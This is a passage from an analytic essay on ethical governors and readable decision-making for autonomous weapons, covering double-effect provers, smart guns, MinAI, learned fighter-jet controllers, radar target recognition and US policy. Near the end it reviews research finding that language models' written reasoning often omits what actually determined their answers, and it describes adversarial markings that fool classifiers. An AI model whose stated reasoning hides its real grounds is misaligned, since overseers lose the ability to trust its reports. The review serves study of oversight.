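| 2. The good outweighs the harm by more than a set margin, γ | Γ ⊢ net value > γ |
| 3. The agent intends a good effect and no bad one | Γ ⊢ I(a, t, a good effect), and Γ ⊬ I(a, t, any bad effect) |
| 4. The harm is not a means to the good | Γ ⊢ no bad effect is a means to a good one |
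| 5. The agent would rather not have to do it | Left for future work |

(The paper's own formula for condition 1 has an extra "not". Read literally, it passes an action only if the program can't prove the action permissible, which is presumably a slip.)

For condition 4, the program deletes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the harm. If the good effect no longer follows, the harm was a means to it.

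The test case was a runaway trolley heading for two people. In one version, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can push someone in front of the trolley, which will stop it but kill that person. Both actions pass the first three conditions. No rule forbids them, and the agent intends to save the two people because it believes it has a duty to. Each death has a value of −1, so saving two people and killing one gives a net value of 1, above the margin of 0.5.

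The two versions differ on condition 4. If the program deletes the person on the side track, the switch still saves the two, so that person's death is a side effect and the agent may go ahead. If it deletes the person whom the agent would push, nothing stops the trolley, so that person's death is a means and the program rejects the push.

The switch problem contained 39 formulas, far fewer than a real street would need. The program took 1.7 seconds to simulate events with and without the switch. Testing conditions 1 and 3 took 0.57 seconds for both versions together, and testing condition 4 took 0.49 seconds for the switch and 0.055 seconds for the push.

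The test gives a sensible result for the ammunition store beside the village well. The store would still blow up without the well, so wrecking the well is a side effect. But the test removes everything about a person, including things unrelated to the harm. Suppose a civilian driver has brought a launcher to a crossroads, and a strike there would kill him too. If the program deletes the driver, the launcher never reaches the crossroads and the strike hits an empty road. The program would therefore class his death as a means, although the attackers gain nothing from it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord called their definition "far from perfect" and warned that it becomes less intuitive when the two effects involve the same objects.

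### What the provers could not do

Condition 5 is missing because it requires reasoning about what the agent would have preferred in a different situation, which is hard to automate. The 2017 system also couldn't handle uncertainty, so it couldn't represent a 90 percent chance that a truck is a launcher. This limitation matters much more for a weapon than for a trolley problem. The group later worked on uncertainty. The 2021 adjudication system by Bringsjord and colleagues weighs conflicting reports from several machines by their likelihood, and a publication list from the group's laboratory, the RAIR Lab (2022), includes a chapter on ethical decisions with "cognitive likelihood".

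The doctrine also requires access to the agent's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagined two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and meant to do it, so only the other complies with the doctrine. Nobody can verify the intentions of a complete black box, and asking it means trusting its answer. A planning program with an explicit goal is easier to check, because the goal shows what it intends. The checker can therefore supervise a neural network only if engineers find a reliable way to read the network's intentions and prohibitions.

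In *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) wrote that a prover for ethics should handle beliefs that agents have about themselves, do simple arithmetic, explain its proofs, and find the most ethical action as well as judge a proposed one. Their algorithm met only some of these requirements. They had no benchmarks against similar provers and had not yet proved that theirs was sound (everything it proves really follows) or complete (it can prove everything that follows).

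Completeness is especially important here because condition 1 and part of condition 3 pass when the program finds *no* proof. If the prover misses a proof that a strike is forbidden, the strike goes ahead. Under the group's 2006 method, a missed proof would have made the weapon hold fire.

### Guns that reason about their user

In *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) proposed putting this kind of reasoning into ordinary firearms. They imagined how it might have stopped the gunman who attacked a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. The AI would have data showing that the rifle was in his car and what purposes and places it was meant for. In the car park it would rule out self-defence and lock the gun. Police guns would have the same AI but would still let officers shoot him if he went on trying to kill people.

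The researchers simulated both decisions on an Apple laptop:

| Simulation | Reasoning | Result | Proof time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker aims at an innocent person | The shot would stop the victim from ever reaching their goals, and double effect doesn't excuse it | Gun locks | Under 1 second |
| Killing the attacker would save four members of law enforcement | Double effect permits the shot | Gun fires | 3 seconds |

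Three seconds is a long time in a gunfight, but nobody had optimised the program, and faster hardware would help. Determining the user's intent is harder than reducing the delay. The programmers specified the intent in the simulations, but a real gun would have to infer it from who is holding it, where it points and what is happening nearby. An error in that inference could disarm a police officer or let a massacre continue.

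The definition of preventing someone from reaching a goal is also rather narrow, because it requires the shooter to know what the victim wants and plans to do. A gunman who fires blindly into a crowd may know neither, so the rule as written could fail to cover him.

Bringsjord and colleagues anticipated the objection that some manufacturers would leave the AI out. They replied that AI elsewhere in a city full of sensors could detect armed attackers on their way and stop them. This might work, but it is a much larger proposal than a lock on a gun, because it would mean watching everyone's movements and guessing their intentions.

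### Blocking only the clearest cases

In *AI in Weapons*, the Australian defence researchers Scholz and Galliott proposed "minimally-just AI", or MinAI, which requires much less of the machine. People always choose the target through the normal military process. The weapon then looks for protected things that they didn't expect to find there, including a red cross, a listed hospital or religious site, a signal of surrender and perhaps wounded fighters. If it detects one, it follows a failsafe instruction instead of the order.

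Scholz and Galliott contrasted this with "maximally-just" AI, which is meant to work out everything that ethics permits and requires. They considered Arkin's governor the most advanced prototype of that kind.

| | Full ethical reasoner | MinAI |
|---|---|---|
| What it promises | To allow only permissible attacks and carry out required ones | To stop attacks on certain protected people, symbols and places |
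| Proportionality | The machine applies it | People judge it beforehand |
| A taxi near the target | Counts towards expected harm | Probably goes unnoticed |
| Effect of a missed fact | May approve or start an unlawful attack | The attack goes ahead as ordered |

The best argument for MinAI, shown in the last row, is that if it misses a red cross, the weapon does what it would have done without MinAI. The argument holds as long as the failsafe sends the weapon somewhere harmless and commanders don't take bigger risks because they expect the module to catch their mistakes.

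Scholz and Galliott wrote that such a weapon would never act to harm protected people, but recognising protected symbols can't ensure this because most civilians don't carry one. Among the disasters they hoped to prevent was a bomb strike on a railway bridge just as a passenger train arrived. A passenger train carries no red cross, so a module that recognised only the listed signs would have let the bomb continue. Programmers could add trains to the list, then buses and crowds, but each addition brings MinAI closer to the general problem of recognising civilians.

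Fighters could also paint a red cross on a launcher. The laws of war forbid this, and Scholz and Galliott suggested that a false cross might even give the fighters away, since analysts could compare it with the Red Cross's own records. MinAI also reacts only to *unexpected* signs, so targeting staff who know that a cross is false can mark it as expected. Without this exception, anyone could stop a missile by painting a red cross, but the exception also means that a real hospital loses its protection if the staff wrongly decide that it is a fake. The weapon's records would at least show that someone had made that decision.

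Less obvious markings could deceive the weapon without people noticing. In one experiment that Scholz and Galliott describe, researchers added marks resembling wear to stop signs, and a neural network classified every one as a speed limit sign. Another group found that standard detectors, which have to locate the sign within a whole scene, still recognised the altered signs. Similar marks might hide a real red cross from a missile or make it detect one that people can't see. Tests on road signs in 2017 are weak evidence of how a modern missile would perform in smoke and darkness and against an enemy who keeps trying new patterns.

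### Tampering, updates and keys

To protect a gun's AI from hackers, Bringsjord and colleagues proposed moving its ethical checks to an "immutable hardware level", though they acknowledged that the challenge needed a longer discussion. A thief would then have to replace a chip instead of deleting a file. How much this helps depends on the weapon. Someone could remove the electronic lock from an ordinary rifle and still fire it with the mechanical trigger. A guided missile needs electronics to steer and detonate, so its designers could make the warhead depend on a signal from the checking chip. A soldier in the field probably couldn't get around this safeguard, but a skilled enemy with enough time might.

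If the hardware can't be changed, a faulty rule would stay in every missile until the army replaced the chip. MinAI suits permanent hardware better than a full reasoner does, because the red cross rarely changes while rules of engagement change with every mission. But even MinAI would need updates as hospitals open and close and recognition software improves. A sensible compromise would be to fix a few basic prohibitions in the chip and allow other changes only with a valid digital signature.

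A major update might also require a legal review. Article 36 of the 1977 treaty requires states to review new weapons, and Scholz and Galliott note that this extends to existing weapons after a change in how they function. Adding MinAI to a missile would therefore require a review. Scholz and Galliott proposed sharing code and images of protected symbols worldwide, which would make the technology cheaper for poorer countries and help testers find its weaknesses. Enemies could study the same material, so the shared system would need regular updates, and possibly more reviews.

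A full ethical substrate would cost much more because someone has to verify the operating system as well as the ethics. In 2015 Govindarajulu and Bringsjord thought very few people had the training for this. They welcomed an American military research programme that turned parts of the work into computer games, so that amateurs could help without knowing logic.

Someone must also hold the keys that sign the updates. *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* proposes that a central authority issue ethics modules, which would work much like printer drivers. A robot without the gun-law module for its jurisdiction couldn't use its gun. That could work for robots sold within one country, but armies at war are unlikely to trust the same authority, or to let any outsider disable their weapons. If an army holds the only key, its commanders can sign looser rules whenever the existing ones get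 in the way.

The army could share control with an independent legal body, so that loosening a basic prohibition would require both signatures. This would prevent a commander in the middle of a battle from removing the ban on attacking hospitals, but a government that makes its own chips could still leave the ban out of the next batch.

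## Learned systems and the case for readable decisions, 2011–2026

A rule locked into a chip still depends on another program to identify what the drone's sensors detect. In recent designs that program is usually a neural network, and in American tests neural networks now also fly fighter jets. If nobody can read the part of a weapon that recognises people and vehicles, the readable rules that depend on it may be much less useful than they seem.

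### From written rules to training

Aircraft have followed written rules since the first autopilots appeared in the early 1910s, Colonel James Valpiani of the US Air Force Test Pilot School told Prince in *The AI Test Force*. He compared this kind of automation to cruise control. A programmer can easily tell a car to stay at 30 miles per hour, but would find it far harder to write rules for New York traffic, with its jaywalkers and stray bicycles.

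Recognising objects is hard for the same reason. Nobody has written down which patterns of light and dark identify a truck from any side, in rain or half hidden by a wall. A neural network doesn't need that definition because it learns from labelled pictures. In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet contest in labelling photographs with an error rate of about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up. Graphics chips had made it practical to train on more than a million pictures, and other researchers soon switched to the same method. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe such networks as widely used for recognising targets in radar images in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*.

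A trained network has millions of numbers, called weights, which turn an image into further numbers and finally into a label. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) gives an example in which the intermediate numbers for "cat" might be the list −0.2, 0.3, −4.2, 5.1 and those for "dog" the list −0.2, 0.4, −4.0, 5.1. The lists are similar because cats and dogs are similar. But no entry stands for whiskers, and a single number usually helps to represent many unrelated things, so an investigator can't find reasons in a log of the network's numbers.

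### A fighter jet under learned control

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the Test Pilot School uses to try out experimental control software. From December 2022 to September 2023, it made 21 test flights for a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which learned controllers flew the jet. The team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that time. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the flights ended with dogfights against a crewed F-16, in which the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI but never had to during the dogfights. When DefenseScoop published *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), the Pentagon had not disclosed who won.

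The controllers operated within a much older set of coded limits. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that these "safety trips" date from the late 1990s and monitor over 200 values. When the jet nears a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called the controllers "completely unproven robots" but rated every test as no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. The arrangement also sped up experiments. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, reported that engineers could swap controllers in minutes.

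Safety trips protect the aircraft and its crew. For weapons rules, such as staying within engagement zones and having a clear line of fire, the Pentagon relied on training the controllers to comply and then testing them. It described this work as done "in advance of formal verification methods", so the evidence that the controllers followed those rules comes from tests rather than formal proof.

In a later project, Have Remy, the jet dodged simulated missiles. Lockheed Martin and the school's students built dozens of controllers in 2025 and flew at least five of them. Most of the manoeuvres were familiar, but Aerospace America describes one in which, to go left, the controller banked right and pushed the nose down, so that the crew floated out of their seats. The pilots couldn't tell from the controller whether this was a discovery or a mistake. That may not matter much for missile evasion,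 since the simulation shows whether the missile hit. A decision to fire at a person can't be checked this way, because people may never find out who the person was.

Learned control has since moved closer to ordinary service. In April 2026 the X-62A made 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, using live infrared data to find a real training jet (DefenseScoop, *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts*, 2026). In July DARPA (2026) announced that an AI had flown a converted standard F-16. Valpiani, who was by then a general and managed the programme, said many hard questions remained about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI. He had earlier told Prince that people find learned algorithms hard to scrutinise, and that the same request can produce two completely different results.

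### What a radar network had learned

Radar can make pictures of the ground at night and through cloud, so armies want programs that recognise vehicles in them. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested such programs on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles. Networks now label about 99 percent of its test images correctly. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) removed the vehicles, leaving only a narrow frame of ground around the edge of each image. A network still identified the missing vehicle 73 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

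It could do this because the training and test images share the same background. A score of 99 percent therefore doesn't establish that a network recognises vehicles. Researchers had warned about this flaw in MSTAR since 2004, so Shaya also tried a newer collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle. The network trained on two simple settings, sandstone and bare soil. It then had to identify vehicles in new images from those settings and in images from a factory site, a town and a wood:

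| What the network could see | Familiar settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Guessing would give 2.5 percent. In new places the network did better without the background, so the background was misleading it.

Devitt describes a human version of this error. A soldier concludes that a man is a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, is treating him. The man is a civilian, but the charity treats fighters too, so the soldier is right by luck. Someone could discover the soldier's bad reasoning by asking him how he knew, whereas finding the network's error took a specially designed experiment.

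A buyer who looks only at ordinary test scores can also miss differences between networks. Shaya compared the first network with one that had already learned from about 180,000 radar images. Both scored 99.1 percent on MSTAR, but the second scored 79 percent with the vehicles removed, so it depended on the background even more than the first.

Radar images change with the angle from which the radar looks down, and an army will have pictures of some vehicles from only some angles. In another of Shaya's experiments, the network had pictures from the right angle for most vehicle types but not for a few, and it recognised those few just 9 percent of the time. When it had no such pictures for any type, it managed 22 percent. Having good pictures of the other vehicles made things worse because the network mostly mistook the few types for ones it had seen from that angle. An army may well hold more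 radar images of enemy launchers than of local delivery lorries, and a network trained on them could mistake lorries for launchers.

### Sixty-eight names on a list

Even a network that recognises the right things can produce mostly wrong targets. Suppose 1,000 people are in a town and 20 of them are combatants. A network identifies combatants correctly 95 percent of the time (its sensitivity) and civilians correctly 95 percent of the time (its specificity). These are its results:

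| | Flagged as combatant | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Civilians | 49 | 931 | 980 |

The network flags 68 people, of whom 49, or 72 percent, are civilians. It flags nearly all of the combatants and only a small share of the civilians, but the civilians far outnumber the combatants.

Now connect the network to an ethical governor with a readable rule against attacking civilians, and suppose the governor requires a certainty of 0.95 that a target is a combatant. If the engineers tested the network on equal numbers of combatants and civilians, 95 percent of the people it flagged really were combatants, so they may well have it report a certainty of 0.95. In the town, the true figure is 28 percent. For each of the 68 people, the governor's decision trace would look like this:

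```
Evidence       target is a combatant (certainty 0.95)
               target within kill zone
Prohibitions   none apply
Obligation     attack combatants in kill zone
Result         attack permitted
```

An investigator could check every step and find no fault. Forty-nine of the traces would record a civilian as a properly identified target.

Engineers could reduce the problem with a better network, but specificity would have to reach about 99.9 percent to cut the number of flagged civilians to one. They could also require a second network to agree. If the two networks made their mistakes independently, they would both flag 18 combatants and two or three civilians. But networks trained on the same pictures tend to make the same mistakes, and two radar networks that both rely on the background could agree and both be wrong.

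The most interesting remedy is to make the assumed share of combatants in the population an explicit input to the program. If someone enters 2 percent, the program can correct the certainty from 0.95 to 0.28, and the governor will hold fire on all 68 people, including the 19 combatants. Nobody knows the true share in a real town, but a commander or a lawyer can at least see the assumption and dispute it, which is hard to do when it is spread across millions of weights inside the network.

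### The case for decisions that people can read

The philosopher Bostrom and the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2011) made an early argument for readable algorithms in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. They imagined a bank whose program assesses mortgage applications without seeing the applicants' race, but approves fewer and fewer black applicants. If the program is a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple questions, an auditor might discover that it penalises people who have lived in poor districts. Finding the reason may be nearly impossible with a complicated neural network. Bostrom and Yudkowsky therefore wanted algorithms with social duties to be "transparent to inspection", as well as predictable and hard to manipulate.

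The first benefit of readable rules for weapons is that people can find errors before they kill anyone. Someone reading a rule can notice that it has no provision for ambulances, without having to stage an attack near one. Lawyers who review new weapons also need to be able to read the rules, because they have to judge how a weapon will behave in places where nobody has tested it. Shaya's results suggest that good scores in familiar places can be almost useless for that purpose.

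The other benefit of readable decisions is that they make it harder to shift blame onto a machine. Bostrom and Yudkowsky pointed out that bureaucrats already use procedures to avoid personal responsibility, and that a machine's impartial verdict could protect them even better. A manual override might not help, because an official who wrongly overrides the machine will be blamed personally, while one who lets it proceed can blame the machine. An officer watching a drone would have the same incentive. If the officer can read the reason for a proposed strike and see that it is a bad one, letting the strike go ahead becomes much harder to justify.

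Ronald Arkin told Weng that deontic logic is more transparent and can explain its reasoning to a person, whereas deep learning may give good results but can't explain a decision afterwards. He kept learning out of his weapon design during missions partly because he feared that a robot that went on learning in the field would start to generalise about what counts as a target.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, called it a myth that readable programs must be less accurate. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, and which needs more than 130 pieces of information. A learning algorithm found three rules that predict this equally well. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to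 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anybody with more than three. Anyone can see what these rules take into account and object to it, for example to the use of a person's sex.

The long form is also more likely to contain a mistake. If clerks make independent mistakes in 1 percent of entries, 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one. A targeting program that draws on 130 facts from an intelligence database would have the same problem.

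Credit scoring offers similar evidence. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) reports that an analyst named Hoadley found that every model with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well. He tried many ways to make the models more complex, but none improved the results.

Rudin's argument is strongest where the data already come in meaningful columns, such as age and previous offences. She acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, though she thinks designers can build some forms of it into vision programs without losing accuracy. An autonomous weapon involves both kinds of problem. The decision whether to fire uses a few named quantities, such as the distance to a hospital and the expected number of deaths, and there is little reason to think that an unreadable program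 would handle them better. Recognising the truck starts from raw pixels, and requiring that step to be fully readable could make the weapon considerably worse.

### The case for judging by results

The main argument against requiring readability is that more people could die. Suppose, in the town with 980 civilians, that a readable classifier has a specificity of 90 percent and an unreadable one 99 percent. The readable one would wrongly flag 98 civilians and the unreadable one about ten. The army would find it hard to justify the 88 additional errors to those civilians on the grounds that its lawyers could follow the readable classifier's reasoning.

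Speed also limits how useful readable decisions can be. According to DefenseScoop, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, thought that the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to react, while an AI needs a microsecond. "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose," he said. A commander can't read even a good explanation in the middle of a dogfight, but readability could still help before and after the battle.

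Devitt, who works in Australian defence research, offers the most careful argument that a weapon can be acceptable even if people cannot read its decisions. She draws on reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief counts as knowledge if it is true and a reliable process produced it. People rightly trust a thermometer without an explanation of its readings because they can check them against the temperature. Skilled people often can't explain what they know either. After many hours of practice, a fighter pilot may know how to avoid detection without being able to put that knowledge into words. Nobody grounds a pilot for this, so it seems unfair to reject a weapon for the same reason.

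The comparison with people is partly right. Soldiers can't fully explain how they recognised a rifle in half a second, and the explanation they give afterwards may be false. But commanders know a great deal about how human perception fails, because they share it. A tired soldier may mistake a spade for a rifle, but not because of the colour of the soil. Devitt expects regulators to demand much higher competence from machines than from people, because an army may copy one network's faults into a thousand drones.

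Reliability also depends on where the process is used. A thermometer gives the right temperature in almost any room. The radar network was reliable on sandstone but wrong more than three times out of four in new settings, and its users might not have known which kind of setting they were in. Devitt's own examples stay within this limit. One is ships' automatic missile defences, which fire only at objects with a particular range, speed and ability to manoeuvre. Those criteria are written rules about quantities radar measures, so the example supports readability as much as it supports reliabilism.

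Some critics of readability worry that enemies can exploit simple rules. If a drone never fires within 200 metres of a hospital, fighters who learn this can park 199 metres away. Unreadable programs can also be manipulated. Bostrom and Yudkowsky gave the example of a luggage scanner that overlooks a pistol if a particular shape lies beside it. An enemy who captures a drone can search by trial and error for shapes that fool it, and the drone's makers may not know that such shapes exist.

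Walmsley, in *AI and the Value of Transparency*, argues that a right to challenge the result may be an acceptable alternative to explanation when nobody can understand how a system reached its output. This right would help someone who has lost a loan or a job, but a person whom a drone has classed as a combatant will usually learn of the decision too late to contest it. Someone else would have to contest it for them before the shot, and would need evidence other than the network's label, such as data from a second sensor or a report from a witness on the ground.

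### Do explanations give the real reasons?

Many engineers hope to avoid the choice by keeping the network and adding a program that explains it. Rudin objects that such an explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it would be equivalent to the network and the network would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the network 90 percent of the time is wrong about one decision in ten, and even one that predicts every decision might use different evidence from the network.

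The most common explanations of image networks are heat maps, which colour the parts of a picture that affected the result. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested these maps in two ways. They replaced a network's weights with random numbers, which destroys everything it has learned, and checked whether the heat map changed. They also trained the network on pictures with random labels. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the heat-map methods fully passed. The others produced similar-looking maps whether or not the network had learned anything, because they largely picked out features of the picture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both tests to networks that find objects within a scene, as a drone's must.

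Even an accurate heat map gives limited information about how a network classified an image. In Rudin's example, a picture of a husky, the map explaining "husky" looks almost the same as the map explaining "flute". A map that highlights a truck would reassure a targeting officer whether the network had classified the truck as a launcher or a lorry.

Heat maps have nevertheless found real faults. Shaya describes an earlier study in which a heat map showed that a network identifying vehicles in radar images with 97.6 percent accuracy relied on the background for six of the ten vehicles. Li and colleagues measured the same fault using Shapley values, which estimate how much each part of an image contributes by averaging the effect of adding it to different combinations of the other parts. People can trust these findings because other researchers confirmed them experimentally, by removing the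 background or the vehicle and measuring the accuracy again.

Researchers have since tried to interpret the network's internal activity directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the first one's internal numbers into a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can name. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic test, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the best recovered 43 percent. All four reconstructed the data fairly well, which researchers often take as a sign of success.

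They then turned to real language models and compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed part of the system at random values, or close to them:

| Test | Ordinary version | Partly random version |
|---|---|---|
| How well automatically written descriptions fitted the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making precise changes to the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

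(In the first row, a language model wrote the descriptions and an automatic procedure scored them.) A high score on these tests is poor evidence that anyone has found the network's real concepts, though the results don't show that every feature is meaningless, because the partly random versions still learned something. A weapons reviewer who received a list of labelled features, including one called "surrendering person", would need to see how switching that feature off affects the decision.

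Language models, which armies have begun to use in targeting, can write out their reasoning in English before they answer. This text resembles a decision trace but may omit what determined the answer. Researchers test for such omissions by adding a hint to the question and, if it changes the model's answer, checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. They also cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake into it to see whether the answer depends on it.

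*Lie to Me* (2026), which tested models of this kind, reviews the earlier results. In one comparison, three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but the researchers had tried only hints in which the user suggested an answer. Another study found that written reasoning was also often unfaithful in everyday use, without planted hints. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines gaps between a model's private working and the answer it shows to the user. The measured rates of faithfulness are uncertain, because *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) found that they vary with the program that does the scoring. Written reasoning is still worth recording because it sometimes reveals a bad motive or a false assumption, but an omission proves very little. If the written reasoning for a strike never mentions that the target was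 praying, the prayer may still have affected the decision.

Even a perfect explanation of a network's decisions covers only that network. Many different networks can perform equally well on the same task, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models with nearly identical accuracy had opposite explanations, with the same fact counting for a decision in one and against it in another. If an army retrains its drones after a month of fighting, the new network may reach the same decisions for different reasons, so reviewers have to start again.

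*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes restricting the network during training so that people can always interpret the result, which is close to what Rudin wanted. If this works for vision as well as language, much of the dispute over readable weapons will become moot, but nobody has yet shown it working for target recognition in combat.

### Putting a readable check around a network

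A hybrid design leaves the learned controller unreadable and surrounds it with rules. The X-62A's safety trips are one example, but they interrupt the flight each time. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tried a gentler method on the same aircraft. Their program, Guardrails, keeps predicting what would happen if the jet immediately began a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees. It calculates the smallest margin, *h*, that the jet would have left before breaking a limit, and then mixes two commands:

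```
λ       = e^(−β × h)
command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command  +  λ × backup command
```

The engineers choose β, which sets how early the program steps in. If β is 2, a margin of 1 gives the backup manoeuvre 14 percent of the control and a margin of 0.1 gives it 82 percent. At the limit, where the margin is 0, the backup manoeuvre has full control.

In September 2024 a test pilot tried to break the limits on altitude, position and g-force enforced by a filter called Guardrails. The filter completed all 14 test points over five flights. Its designers also intend it to supervise AI pilots, which these flights did not test. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had earlier put a similar filter around a learned controller in a simulation of the X-62A, and the filter kept the simulated aircraft within its limits.

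The jet exceeded the g-force limit by fractions of a g. In the engineers' simplified equations, the aircraft never overshoots, so capping the command guarantees the limit. The real jet overshot because it responded with a slight delay. A fraction of a g is harmless, but an unexpected overshoot could matter more at the edge of a no-fire zone.

The Air Force has begun to combine the two parts. In April 2026 it installed another company's controller on the X-62A and tested improved rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

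These checks work well because instruments measure altitude, position and g-force directly. The program doesn't have to recognise anything, so it doesn't matter that nobody can read the controller's reasons. But a rule against shooting civilians gets its main input from the kind of network it is supposed to restrain.

A recent design for robot arms illustrates the difference. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, combined a small language model with a written rule. The model had learned from short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions. It reads a description of the arm's next task and estimates the probability that the task is unsafe. The governor turns this into a risk score:

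```
risk =  0.6 × probability that the task is unsafe
      + 0.2 × (1 − probability of the likelier answer)
      + 0.2 × variance of the two probabilities

IF risk < threshold:   carry out the task
OTHERWISE:             move the arm to a safe position
```

The second term is meant to add caution when the model is unsure, but the third is largest when the model is sure, so it partly offsets the second. With only two possible answers, the total always rises with the probability of "unsafe", so the governor would make the same decisions if it compared that probability alone with a suitable threshold. The score also can't exceed 0.7, even when the model is certain that a task is unsafe, so an engineer who set a cautious-sounding threshold of 0.8 would disable the governor. Anyone who can do the arithmetic can find both faults, which is an argument for readable rules.

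The language model's faults are harder to find. Its results on 2,782 descriptions were:

| | Model's answer: acceptable | Model's answer: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable tasks | 1,173 | 324 |
| Unsafe tasks | 419 | 866 |

The governor was right 73 percent of the time and missed a third of the unsafe tasks. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut call it a conservative filter, but it produced more misses than false alarms, and a conservative filter should do the reverse. They acknowledge that it had partly memorised its training examples. Its error on those examples fell almost to zero during training, while its error on new ones roughly tripled. They also tested it only on written descriptions of tasks, without cameras or a physical arm, so it never had to detect a person nearby.

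Much stronger language models than this one already exist and would make fewer mistakes, but the readable rule would still rely on the model's output. A weapon's governor can reduce this dependence by adding rules based on instrument measurements. It could forbid any shot outside a mapped area, after a set time, or beyond a fixed number of missiles, regardless of what the network has recognised. Such rules limit the total harm but don't make any single identification more accurate. In the town with 20 combatants, a drone that fired one missile at each of four people picked at random from the network's list of 68 would hit, on average, about three civilians.

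## Inspection in military policy and treaty talks, 2012–2026

An army can inspect a weapon's decisions only if engineers have built the weapon to allow it, which they are more likely to do if a rule requires it. Since 2012 the US Department of Defense, NATO and a UN expert group have used words such as "transparent", "traceable" and "explainable" in texts on military autonomy. To see how much these words require, consider a drone whose neural network has picked the right targets in every test. Its makers have documented its training, but nobody can tell why it picks one truck and not another. A rule that demanded readable decisions would keep this drone out of service, but one that demanded only testing and human judgement might allow it.

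### From failures to explanations

Ash Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in 2012. A main aim was to prevent "unintended engagements". The definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, covered force that harms people or objects the operators did not intend to target, including more collateral damage than the law or the orders allow. The 2012 text required controls that trained operators could readily understand, with traceable feedback on the system's status, but had no rule about explaining the technology behind them.

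The 2023 revision added such a rule in its clause on technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and that the directive did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon.

The clause is weaker than it first appears because it covers technologies and data sources rather than decisions, and people do the explaining, not the weapon. An engineer could arguably satisfy it by describing how she trained the drone's network and on which pictures, even if she couldn't explain a single shot. "Relevant personnel" might mean the maker's programmers, military lawyers or the commander who sends the drone. The directive also requires only "appropriate" technologies of this kind, in keeping with the harm a mistake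 could do. It makes sense to examine a missile more closely than a radio jammer, but the directive doesn't specify how closely to examine either.

The testing rules are much more detailed. The Department of Defense requires realistic trials against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures, and testers must look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. After a weapon enters service, officials must watch for changes in its surroundings that require more tests. Such monitoring would have been useful for the radar network that did well on sandstone but badly in towns and woods.

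Most fully autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons that defend ships or bases against incoming missiles are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms become "substantially" different from those the officials approved, but the directive doesn't define the word. The missing definition matters for learned controllers because tests must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram them on new data. A reviewer who checks only a retrained network's decisions could miss a change in how it reaches them.

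In these reviews, officials must verify that the weapon's controls are easy to understand and that any AI in it is consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. The checklist doesn't mention explainable technology, so it covers inspection mainly through those principles.

### Traceable and explainable AI

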